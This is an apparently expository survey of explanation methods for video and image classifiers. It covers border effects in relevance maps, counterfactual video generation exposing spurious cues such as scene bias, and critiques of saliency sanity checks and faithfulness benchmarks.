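A network trained on short video snippets might learn to concentrate on the first and last frames just because they differ most from each other, so comparing them reveals the most about what moved. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so most of them add little to what the others already show. This would explain the border effect more simply than a shortage of context does.

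The step-size experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because wider steps both give the network more context and make neighbouring frames less alike.

The smallest step is more informative because it repeats one frame 16 times, so no frame contains anything the others lack. Yet Anders and colleagues found a strong border effect at small steps. The preference for the first and last frames must therefore be part of the trained network, and can't just be a response to differences between its input frames. Redundant frames could still have caused it during training.

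A better test is to use inputs that span the entire video, with no footage before or after them. If missing context causes the border effect, the effect should disappear with these inputs. Fan and colleagues mainly used inputs of this kind. They divided each video into equal segments, took one frame from each, and computed relevance with a contrastive version of the method, which subtracts a pixel's relevance for other classes.

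According to the paper's main text, the networks trained on Kinetics still relied more on the first and last frames when they were given the whole video. This would count against the idea of looking beyond the input. Networks trained on Something-Something V2, a set of short videos of people handling objects, relied more on the middle frames, which would also show that the pattern depends on the videos. In a clip of someone putting one thing onto another, the decisive moment may well come in the middle.

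The paper contradicts itself on Kinetics. Its appendix compares frames spread over the video with consecutive frames, and reports higher relevance at the ends for one kind of input and in the middle for the other. But it calls both kinds "uniform", its term for frames spread over the video. It explains the end-heavy pattern by noting that the first and last of a run of consecutive frames tend to differ most, which suggests that this pattern belongs to the consecutive frames. If so, the border effect appears in short snippets and vanishes when the input spans the video, as Anders and colleagues would predict. The main text implies the opposite for the same network, so the Kinetics result can't settle the question until someone repeats the experiment.

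I3D makes a prediction at each frame and averages these predictions. For each prediction, Fan and colleagues measured the shortest run of frames that contained 97.5% of the relevance. With 16 input frames, this run averaged 6.6 frames for Kinetics and 8.2 for Something-Something V2. To check this, they replaced all frames outside a window around each frame with copies of the frames at the window's edges. Accuracy stopped improving once the window was about 8 frames wide for Kinetics and 10 for Something-Something V2.

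So these networks did not use much of the context they had, which is odd if they were short of context. C3D may rely on the ends of the snippet more than I3D does, because it reduces all 16 frames to a single prediction. When Fan and colleagues retrained 16-frame networks to use fewer of the per-frame predictions, each prediction drew on a longer stretch of video.

A third possible cause is padding. A filter that spans three frames covers a frame and its neighbour on each side, but the first and last frames of a snippet have only one neighbour. Tran and colleagues therefore padded their clips in time, presumably with the usual zeros. Trained filters also tend to respond to change. *ConvNet Architecture Search for Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017) found that all the filters it examined in a later network trained on Sports-1M varied over time.

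In a motionless scene, a filter that subtracts the previous frame from the next one outputs zero everywhere except at the two ends, where it subtracts a real frame from blank padding or the other way round. The end frames would then produce strong activity just because they are next to the padding. This would explain why the effect is strongest for a repeated frame and why it weakens with wider steps, as real changes appear in the middle. It would also explain why the effect is absent before training, since random filters rarely cancel out so neatly. None of these studies tested the idea, but an easy test would be to pad the snippet with copies of its end frames and compute the shares again.

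A high share of relevance in the end frames doesn't show that the network needs them. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) separated the motion-related parts of a heatmap from the static ones and found that a 3D network depended heavily on the static surroundings. For a network like that, the frames of a half-second snippet are nearly interchangeable, because the second frame could supply the same trees and trampoline if the first were missing.

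Perturbation can test this directly. It also applies to more kinds of network than relevance propagation, which needs modified rules for the backward pass and does not suit every architecture, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*. One could replace the first two and last two frames of each snippet with copies of their nearest neighbours, and compare the drop in the class score with the drop from replacing four frames in the middle. Copies are a better filler than blank frames, which gave Fan and colleagues worse results in their window test. If the score hardly changed in either case, C3D could do without the frames to which deep Taylor decomposition assigns the most relevance.

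## What other spurious cues have explanations exposed in video classifiers?

Adding up relevance frame by frame, as in the study of the border effect, shows when the evidence a classifier uses appears, but not what that evidence is. Three newer methods are designed to identify the evidence. One of them, which alters a video until its label changes, exposed a cue that is hard to see in any single frame.

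### A mask that follows the action

The mask search that fixes the visible area in advance carries over to video, with one mask per frame. In their 2021 paper on perturbing videos, Li and colleagues built such a search and called it STEP:

1. Choose the share v of the video that may stay visible, such as 5%.
2. Blur everything outside the mask, frame by frame, and search by gradient descent for the mask that gives the class the highest probability.
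3. Repeat for shares of 10%, 15% and 20%.
4. Add up the four masks and smooth the sum into a heatmap.

To keep the visible share at v, the method sorts the mask values from highest to lowest and compares them with a list of ones followed by zeros, in which the share of ones is v. The penalty grows with the difference between the two lists.

A second penalty keeps the visible region consistent across frames. Without it, the search may leave large areas visible in some frames and almost nothing in others. Li and colleagues reason that evidence in a video usually lasts for a while and changes little from one frame to the next, so the visible region should form a tube through time. Because tubes can take too many shapes for one formula to describe, the method averages the mask over small ellipsoids in space and time, and favours masks whose visible parts fill whole ellipsoids.

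This makes the maps more coherent, but it also assumes that the evidence forms a tube, so the search could miss a cue that appears for only a single frame. The blur is another weakness because it removes detail but leaves large movements visible, such as a person crossing the picture. If a network recognised an action from coarse movement alone, its score might stay high with very little of the video left unblurred, and the map would then reveal little about the movement.

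### Attention as a heatmap

Video transformers compute how strongly each tile of a frame should draw on every other tile. These attention weights are a by-product of every prediction, so reading them costs almost nothing. Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, turned them into maps for TimeSformer, a transformer that divides each frame into 196 tiles. If q is a vector computed from one tile, k a vector computed from another, and D their length, then the weight between the two tiles is proportional to

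exp( q · k / √D ),

scaled so that the weights from each tile add up to one. STAA takes the weights from the last layer and averages them to get a score for every tile and every frame. The raw maps flickered and spread over entire frames. Wang and Liu therefore set a tile's score to zero unless it was at least one standard deviation above the frame's mean.

In a test on 12,000 videos from Kinetics, the method took 0.16 seconds per explanation, compared with 5.6 seconds for a version of SHAP that scored eight stretches of each video and 47 seconds for LIME, which perturbs individual frames.

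The quality of the maps is harder to judge. The thresholding raised the paper's faithfulness score from 0.19 to 0.84. The printed formula defines this score as one minus the average change in the prediction after masking the important regions, so a high value would mean that masking them hardly changed the prediction. In the text, a high value means the opposite. Either the formula or the text must be wrong, and until someone checks which, the score is not evidence that the maps are faithful.

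Raw attention also isn't tied to a class, so the map for a video is the same whether one asks about "kicking" or "hand waving". *Emoception* (Xia, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the map specific to one class by multiplying the attention weights in each layer by the gradient of that class's score, dropping negative products, and combining the layers. This requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. The paper applies the method to a transformer that predicts from video game footage whether a player's arousal is rising, falling or stable.

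### Changing the video until the label changes

A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an input that makes the network give a different label. In an image, the change might be to a texture or colour, but in a video it often has to affect a movement, and the frames have to stay consistent with each other.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, presented a method for this called BTTF. It uses a video generator that starts from a still image and random noise, and turns the noise into the frames that follow. With the image fixed, the noise alone determines the video, so looking for a different video means looking for different noise. The search has two stages:

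1. Take the original video's first frame as the image, and adjust the noise until the generated video resembles the original.
2. Choose a target class, show the generated video to the classifier, and keep adjusting the noise until the classifier gives the target label.

The second stage minimises

cost = −ln p(target) + λ · (change in style),

where p(target) is the classifier's probability for the target class. The style term compares the colour statistics of each frame with those of the original frame and ignores positions, so objects can move without a penalty.

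The first stage prevents unnecessary changes. When Wang and colleagues used both stages to turn a "salute" into a "cheer", the actor stayed in place and raised both arms. When they skipped the first stage, the actor stepped to the right before raising them. The classifier was 98% confident in "cheer" both times, but someone who saw only the second video might have thought the step mattered.

The generator also accepts text. Wang and colleagues gave it the same neutral prompt every time, so that only the classifier provided information about the target class. A prompt such as "a person kicking" would have let the generator use what it had already learned about kicks.

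One experiment compared BTTF with an adversarial attack, which adds faint noise designed to change the label. On a classifier of facial expressions, the attack changed the label every time and BTTF did so in 99% of cases. The attack also altered the videos far less, but its noise was meaningless to a viewer, whereas BTTF changed the expression on the face. BTTF takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor for a four-second video.

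### A step backward labelled "kicking"

Wang and colleagues trained a video transformer on NTU RGB+D, a dataset of 60 kinds of human action, and used BTTF to generate videos that the transformer labelled "kicking". The videos consistently showed someone stepping backward instead of kicking.

This is because many of the training clips labelled "kicking" show two people, one who kicks and one who moves back to dodge. Moving back is a spurious cue, since people also do it when nobody is kicking.

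A developer could easily miss this in a still heatmap. A map that marked both people would look plausible. If it marked only the person dodging, the developer might suspect something, but the map would be equally consistent with a network that recognises someone being kicked. A person halfway through a step backward can also look much like a person halfway through a step forward, so marking that person in one frame doesn't show which movement influenced the classification.

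Another of Wang and colleagues' datasets isolates the problem. Each video shows one shape moving up, down, left or right, and the direction determines the class. No single frame reveals the direction. Even a faithful heatmap would presumably mark the shape whatever the class. BTTF, by contrast, changed the direction in which the shape moved.

The kicking result is striking but uncertain. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with examples but don't report how many of the generated videos showed a retreat. The classifier was right on only 54.2% of videos, so a more accurate one might not make the same mistake. They had also fine-tuned the generator on the classifier's training set, so both models had learned from clips of people dodging. This may explain why the search arrived at a retreat rather than a kick, though it can't explain why the classifier labelled the retreat "kicking".

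The result shows at most that stepping backward is enough to produce the label in those videos. The classifier may also recognise a real kick by someone standing alone. Testing the classifier on real footage of people stepping backward with nothing in front of them, and of people kicking a ball alone, would show how much it depends on each movement.

### Scenery instead of action

Action classifiers can also do well without using any movement, because people tend to swim in pools and bowl in bowling alleys. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how well scenery alone predicts the action in UCF-101, a dataset of 101 actions. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a network already trained to recognise places. The classifier identified the correct action in 59.7% of videos, compared with 1.0% by chance.

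They express this as a scene bias

B = ln( accuracy from scene features / accuracy by chance ),

which is ln(59.7 / 1.0) = 4.09 for UCF-101. For Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of dive that all take place in similar surroundings, B is 1.26, so scene features do only about 3.5 times better than chance.

B describes the dataset and doesn't prove that any action classifier uses the scenery. To reduce such use, Choi and colleagues added two penalties when training a 3D convolutional network. One applied if a second network could identify the type of scene from the first network's internal features. The other applied if the first network was confident about the action when all the people were covered with a grey-like average colour. The second network identified the scene in 29.7% of videos without the penalties and 2.9% with them, where chance is 0.3%.

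They then fine-tuned both versions on other datasets:

| Dataset | Standard training | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| UCF-101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The relative gain was larger where scene bias was lower (correlation −0.90), as would be expected if the penalties had made the network rely less on scenery. But the correlation rests on only seven data points from three datasets, so it is weaker than it sounds. Choi and colleagues also show class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, that highlight the surroundings for the standard network and the actors for the network trained with the penalties. These are selected examples, so they can only illustrate the point.

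### People in the wrong place

A more direct test separates the people in a video from the background. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes a toolkit that makes three versions of a video. One has the people erased and the gap filled in, one has everything but the people covered with a single colour, and one puts the people onto the background of a different action. If a classifier keeps half its accuracy on the first version, it can evidently classify many videos without seeing the people in them.

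*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used the third version to test several kinds of model. It counted how often a model named the person's action and how often it named the action that belonged to the background. In the harder setting, the model could choose any of 400 actions. In the easier one, it had five choices, including the person's action and the background's, so random guessing would pick each 20% of the time.

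| Model | Choices | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Every model named the action associated with the background more often than the action the person was performing. Slow-Only is a convolutional video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match images with text and received only the middle frame, so they could not use motion. The two versions of InternVL3 are language models that accept video.

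The larger InternVL3 was better at naming the person's action but chose the background's action almost as often as the smaller one. When given more frames, the model named the person's action more often and the background's action less often. Short inputs may therefore encourage reliance on scenery, which would be another drawback of training on snippets.

The effect varied greatly with the background. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time when the background came from a weather forecast, but it never predicted the background's action when the background came from a clip of someone playing the clarinet, which can happen almost anywhere.

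Some of these results may overstate how much the models rely on scenery. The background of "cutting pineapple", which misled CLIP in 70% of cases, presumably still contains the pineapple. If the toolkit cuts out only the person, a violinist may also appear on a baseball field without a violin, which would make the action hard for anyone to identify. Rendered videos avoid these problems. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested five models on the same animated actions in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a stadium. In the park, the models tended towards a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing.

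Removing the scenery altogether is a poor remedy because scenery is often useful evidence, like the bicycle under a rider. In a smaller experiment with 50 actions, Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on people cut out from their backgrounds. The share of swapped videos in which it predicted the background's action fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%. Adding training videos of people pasted onto unrelated photographs reduced the background errors less, to 14.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy only to 46.6%.

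### Still appearance instead of motion

A classifier that ignores the scenery might still ignore motion, because a single frame also shows the person's clothes, equipment and pose. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, call information "static" if one frame provides it and "dynamic" if it takes several. To find out which kind a network's internal features carry, they compared its responses to two kinds of video pair:

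- In a static pair, both videos have the same frames, but one has them in shuffled order.
- In a dynamic pair, both videos show the same movement, but in different artistic styles that alter colour and texture.

If a network responds almost identically to a static pair, the order of the frames hardly matters to it. Let S be the average correlation between a network's responses to the two videos of a pair. Kowal and colleagues convert the correlations into shares, with a pair of identical videos (S = 1) as a reference:

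static share = exp(S_static) / ( exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1) ),

and likewise for the dynamic share. The table gives the shares in the last layer for Slow-Only and for Fast-Only, a network that receives more frames at shorter intervals.

| Training data | Slow-Only, static | Slow-Only, dynamic | Fast-Only, static | Fast-Only, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
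| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

The formula understates the differences. The first row implies that the correlation for Slow-Only is about 0.95 when the frames are shuffled and 0.37 when the style changes, so shuffling a Kinetics-style video barely affects what the network computes. All the single-stream networks in the study except Fast-Only were heavily biased towards static information, including the transformers.

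However, the two changes may not be equally drastic, because repainting a video alters every pixel, while shuffling a video with little motion alters almost nothing. The comparisons between datasets are also imperfect because each dataset uses its own test videos.

A second experiment supports the ranking of the datasets. Kowal and colleagues trained and tested networks on shuffled frames, so the networks couldn't use temporal order. Accuracy fell most on Something-Something V2, where classes such as moving an object from left to right and from right to left differ only in direction. It fell less on Diving48, although its creators had designed it to require motion. This is compatible with Diving48's low scene bias, because the pools look similar and reveal little about the dive, while a diver's pose in a few frames may reveal a good deal, in any order.

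### Will the pedestrian cross?

Most of this evidence comes from sport and everyday actions. A comparable task in driving is to predict from a short video whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) studied five networks for this task on PIE, six hours of video recorded from a car in clear daylight. The networks receive four inputs: the box around the pedestrian in each frame, the pedestrian's pose, a cropped image of the pedestrian and immediate surroundings, and the car's speed.

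Azarmi and colleagues measured an input's importance by shuffling its values between videos and recording how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling across the whole dataset could combine a pedestrian at a red light with the speed of a car on an open road, so they sorted the videos into 16 contexts and shuffled within each one. The contexts were based on features such as the type of road, the traffic light and the car's distance and speed.

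Azarmi and colleagues found that the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed were critical inputs. They also shuffled values across contexts and concluded that the speed input may bias the predictions. Their method ranks whole inputs, so it can't show which part of the cropped image a network used.

A car's speed can help predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In an example from *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020), a car slows down to let a pedestrian waiting at the roadside pass. A model with access to the map and the car's motion quickly predicted that the pedestrian would cross, while a model with only the pedestrian's data did not.

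But a car may also slow down because its driver already thinks someone is about to cross. In recordings of human driving, low speed would then partly reflect the driver's own prediction. A network in an automated car that brakes only after the network predicts a crossing would not have that cue, so it could score well on recorded data and still react late on the road.

Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This rate describes the interaction better, but it may still contain the hint because it also changes when a driver brakes.

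## How far can the heatmaps themselves be trusted?

Most of the cues described so far were found in heatmaps or in statistics computed from them. But a heatmap depends on the explanation method and the image as well as on the network. If a heatmap outlines a cyclist, the network may have relied on her, or the method may outline whatever stands out in an image.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a heatmap, replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. Replacing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain what it learned. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a photo classifier, in 17 stages from the output back to the input.

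Scrambling a network's weights layer by layer changed the maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Maps made with Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, looked the same at every stage. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced part of this result to a bug in the code, but scrambling the last layer still didn't change the Guided Backpropagation maps in their own runs.

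In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still covered most of the digit, and an analyst might well have accepted it as an explanation. The method's maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network.

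Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its standard form, it multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the input image remain visible in the heatmap. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling, although the signs of the values had changed almost at once. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, which removes the part that responded to the scrambling.

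Occlusion and mask searches are safe from this objection. Their values come from the network's own outputs, so they can't ignore its weights.

### Relevance propagation and the last layers

The video results have a more serious problem. For C3D, Anders and colleagues used the positive rule, in which a neuron passes relevance only to neurons that contributed positively. Sixt and colleagues showed that this rule gradually erases the difference between classes.

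A made-up network with two neurons in each layer, left and right, illustrates this. Each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron on the same side in the layer below and 40% to the other. Suppose all the relevance for "rider" starts at the left neuron and all the relevance for "person" at the right.

| Layers passed | "Rider": left / right | "Person": left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
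| 1 | 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% |
| 3 | 50.4% / 49.6% | 49.6% / 50.4% |

After three layers, the maps for the two classes are almost the same. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting point into the same pattern at a different scale. Rescaling the maps for display then removes the difference in scale. The rule described earlier for Dreyer and colleagues' street scenes doesn't have this flaw, because it retains negative contributions, which can keep the patterns different.

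The effect is strong in real networks. Sixt and colleagues compared each map for the correct class with a map for a random class on VGG-16, a standard classifier. The similarity was close to its maximum of 1 with the positive rule, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that passed. In a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Convolutions slow this convergence because each neuron passes relevance only to its neighbourhood, but the maps for ResNet-50 converged too.

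In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) also questioned the theory behind the rule. The Taylor expansion is exact only if the chosen point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the network's gradient stays the same along a path between the two points. In a small test network, each of the four rules they examined sometimes chose a point outside that region. They also proved that if the chosen points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any heatmap.

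In one experiment, they repeated a study of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Relevance propagation again marked the right object very well, but the map didn't change when they asked for the map of a wrong answer. It did change when they asked a different question, because this network combines the question with the image features before its final layers. A test that only checks whether the map falls on the right object would not have revealed the problem.

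C3D's heatmap of the athlete's hands may therefore not explain "tumbling" in particular, and might look much the same for another sport. The border effect is better supported because it concerns frames rather than classes, and squared gradients, which don't converge in this way, showed it too. The untrained control is weaker support than it seems. It replaced the weights of every layer, including the early ones, so it can't show whether the maps depended on the late ones. Scrambling only C3D's last layers would test that.

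### The case for the defence

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied to these criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them helped develop relevance propagation and so have a stake in it, but readers can check their arguments.

They point out that a map of pure noise would do extremely well in a scrambling test, because two unrelated noise patterns never look alike. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from noise. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. In a ResNet, some signals bypass each layer, and scrambling a single layer sometimes barely changed the output.

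They also tested trained networks on 1,000 photographs. They blurred the 30 regions with the highest scores in each heatmap and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did clearly better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, the opposite of their ranking in the scrambling tests.

This explains why a good map might keep some of its structure after scrambling, but not why the maps for a cat and a dog are the same in an unscrambled network. The blurring result may have a related cause. Most of these photographs show one kind of object, so a method that marked the most prominent object regardless of class would do well. Sixt and colleagues give the same reason why the flaw went unnoticed for so long. Such a method would do less well on a street scene, where riders, pedestrians and cars appear side by side.

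*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports the defence on one point. It used images containing both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Even Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. So whether a method passes a sanity check depends partly on the task. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to reconcile such findings by proposing that these maps represent the input information a network used, rather than a score for each input.

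Both sides agree that a heatmap should change when the network does. Binder and colleagues recommend scrambling the network only to check whether the map changes, not to rank methods by how much it changes. That seems right, and a map that doesn't change at all still counts against its method.

### Images unlike anything in training

Occlusion and mask searches have a different weakness. A network trained on ordinary streets had no training images of a rider on a flat grey background or a street with a grey square in it. Its score may fall because the change removed evidence it uses, or just because the image is too unlike its training data.

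One answer is a retraining test called ROAR, described by Sixt and colleagues, which removes the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy must mean that useful information has gone. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse in this test than a random choice of pixels. But ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. If someone removed every bicycle and retrained, the new network might learn to recognise riders by the road, and the result would be weak evidence of how much the original network had relied on bicycles.

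Another answer is a more natural filler. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, point out that blackening a dark patch changes as little as blurring a smooth one, while strong noise ruins the image. They instead replace each patch with pieces cut from other images in the same collection. The value of a patch is

value = average over replacements of ( Dice after replacement − Dice before ),

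where the Dice score measures how well the network segments the request region. They use up to 50 replacements per patch, but skip any patch for which three trial replacements make hardly any difference. A negative average means that the original patch was helping, and a positive one means that it was doing harm, so the map shows evidence both for and against the label.

In a street scene, a replacement patch might itself contain a bicycle, which is one reason to average over many replacements. It might also put a car bumper in the sky, making the picture as a whole unnatural even though each piece is natural. The method was designed for scans and skin photographs, in which one patch can more plausibly replace another.

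Grid saliency starts from an object on a blank background, but the strangeness of that image is a weak objection to the method's aggregate results. For riders, importance shifted towards bicycles compared with the nearby-pixel baseline, and in the synthetic digit benchmark nearly all of it fell on the planted texture. If the strangeness were the main problem, almost any piece of real street should help to restore the score, and the maps would mark the surroundings indiscriminately. The objection is harder to dismiss for a single map, which has no such baseline for comparison.

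### A benchmark for segmentation heatmaps

With so many ways to go wrong, it would help to know which method is the most faithful. The 2026 benchmark by Sakib and colleagues tries to measure this for segmentation. For each image, they take the most common object class and let M be its true area. The score s is the average probability that the network gives to the class within M. They then hide pixels by replacing them with a mean value, and compute two numbers:

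target deletion drop = ( s − s with the top 20% of pixels inside M hidden ) / s

off-target deletion drop = ( s − s with the top 20% of pixels outside M hidden ) / s

The "top" pixels are those ranked highest in the heatmap. If hiding the top pixels inside a car lowers s from 0.8 to 0.4, the target drop is 0.5. A large target drop means that those pixels mattered. For the off-target drop, only the size counts, not the sign, and a large value is a fault. Stability is the average correlation between the heatmap for an image and the heatmaps for slightly altered copies, such as ones with added noise or changed brightness.

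The table compares occlusion with elementwise gradients (Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one position). The values are averages over runs with three networks.

| Images | Method | Target drop | Off-target drop, sign ignored | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD | Elementwise gradients | 0.223 | 0.268 | 0.978 |
| SBD | Occlusion | 0.453 | 0.177 | 0.827 |
| Pascal VOC | Elementwise gradients | 0.287 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
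| Pascal VOC | Occlusion | 0.522 | 0.249 | 0.821 |

Occlusion's target drop is about twice as large, but its maps are less stable and take far longer to compute. To get some of both, Sakib and colleagues combine the gradient map G and the occlusion map O:

combined map = 0.65 · G · (1 + 0.35 · O) + 0.35 · O.

The product gives more weight to pixels that both methods highlight, and the last term keeps pixels that only occlusion highlights. The combined map had a larger target drop than elementwise gradients in all 17 runs, but on average its drop was smaller than occlusion's.

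Occlusion has an unfair advantage here because the benchmark grades a map the same way occlusion builds one, by hiding parts of the image and recording how far s falls. Occlusion maps also consist of solid blocks. Hiding a block removes everything in it, while hiding the scattered pixels that a gradient map highlights may leave enough of the image visible between them to keep s high.

The ranking also reverses when the test adds pixels instead of removing them. In the insertion test, Sakib and colleagues started from a blank image, put back the top pixels inside M, and measured how much of the score returned. Seg-Grad-CAM, with its broad maps, did best on both datasets, and occlusion did worst (0.281 against 0.097 on SBD). They treat insertion as a secondary check, but removal tests whether the marked pixels were necessary and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. Calling occlusion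 "the most faithful" therefore assumes that necessity matters more.

A heatmap can be highly stable without reflecting how the network works. An edge detector's output, for example, would hardly change under a little noise, but it doesn't depend on the network.

The benchmark uses Pascal VOC and SBD, which are not street-scene datasets, and shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a distant cyclist in a Cityscapes image would be barely visible. The differences in target drop are large compared with the spread between runs, but Sakib and colleagues did no formal significance tests and present their results as trends.

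### Marking the bicycle as a fault

The off-target drop can penalize a heatmap for correctly showing that a network relies on context. Suppose a network's score for a rider falls by half, from 0.9 to 0.45, when the bicycle is hidden. The bicycle lies outside the rider's area, so a map that correctly ranks it first among the surroundings gets an off-target drop of 0.5, while a map that ranks a patch of irrelevant sky first gets zero. The benchmark would rate the second map higher, although only the first shows what the network used.

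The measure conflates whether the network depends on an object's surroundings with whether the map shows that dependence. The dependence may or may not be a fault of the network, but a large drop should count in the map's favor. A fairer test would hide the top-ranked pixels outside the object, separately hide an equally large random set outside it, and score the map by how much larger the first drop is.

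Ignoring the sign adds to the problem, because rises in probability count the same as falls. The value of 0.982 in the table comes mostly from one network, DeepLabV3, which had a value of about 2.565 in both of its runs, while the other two networks had values of about 0.265 and 0.116. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so hiding the surroundings must have raised DeepLabV3's probability for the true class. This probably happened in images where that probability was very low to begin with, so dividing by s inflated the change.

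In such images, the surroundings lowered the score for the correct label. A developer would want to know that, because it happened with the cow mistaken for a horse. This effect may also explain why occlusion has the lower off-target values. Occlusion ranks highest the cells whose removal lowers the score, so it avoids those whose removal raises it.

### Other comparisons, other winners

*Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI* (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, 2024) compared four explanation methods on street images from the Zurich part of Cityscapes, using networks trained on other photographs, and chose Grad-CAM as the best. Grad-CAM took 4 seconds, while Feature Ablation took 117 and LIME took 144. The two slower methods switch off parts of the image and rerun the network.

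The comparison provides little evidence about faithfulness because none of its measures tests whether the marked pixels affected the prediction. One measure is the share of the area inside the object's true outline that the map marks strongly. Grad-CAM covered 47% of the car area, and Feature Ablation and LIME both covered 92.9%. If a network recognised cars by the road, a faithful map would mark the road instead of the car and score poorly on this measure.

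The robustness measure is also weak because it compares a map's average value before and after a change in brightness, and that average can stay the same even if the highlighted areas move. On the outline measure, Feature Ablation and LIME have the same scores to three decimal places for both cars and people, more likely because they scored the same predefined regions than because their findings about the network match. The heatmap comparison also appears to use only one scene.

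Explanation methods also disagree on tasks other than segmentation. In *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025) trained a network to recognise places in an office from the objects visible there, then used four explanation methods to estimate which classes of object mattered. They report that the methods broadly agreed on the most and least useful classes but disagreed on the ones in between.

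Their rankings agree less than that. Attention weights ranked couches first out of six classes in all three runs, while Integrated Gradients ranked them fourth or fifth. After adjusting for how common each class was, they found that removing couches did more damage than removing any other class except trash cans. Yet Integrated Gradients scored best on their faithfulness test, which measured the effect of keeping or dropping individual objects, so a method can evidently do well on average and still be wrong about a particular class.

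Some disagreement is harmless, since methods that measure different things should give different maps. In the invented rider scene, occlusion marked nothing and grid saliency marked the bicycle, and both were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many apparent failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the filler, the baseline image or the propagation rule. If two maps differ only in an unstated filler, they may not contradict each other about the network, even though they appear to.

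### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

Using a heatmap to discover an unsuspected cue is harder, and more useful, than using it to look for one that is already suspected, such as a watermark.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on planted cues, then assessed heatmaps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training images that influenced a prediction, assuming that the user didn't know the cue. All three were ineffective, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object.

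The blur result makes sense because a heatmap can only mark locations in an image. If a camera had recorded most of the riders in a dataset slightly out of focus, a network could use the blur as a cue, and that cue would be everywhere in the image. Even a faithful heatmap might spread over the whole scene or follow its edges, which would give a developer no reason to suspect the camera's focus.

The heatmaps also sometimes indicated that a network relied on a cue when it didn't. This may be as harmful as a missed cue, since it leads developers to retrain a network to fix a fault it doesn't have.

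*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations of networks that learned a spurious cue with explanations of networks that didn't. This is a sensible way to test whether an explanation method's output contains a trace of the cue. But a developer usually has only one network and no clean version to compare it with, and a person may not be able to see a difference that a statistic can detect.

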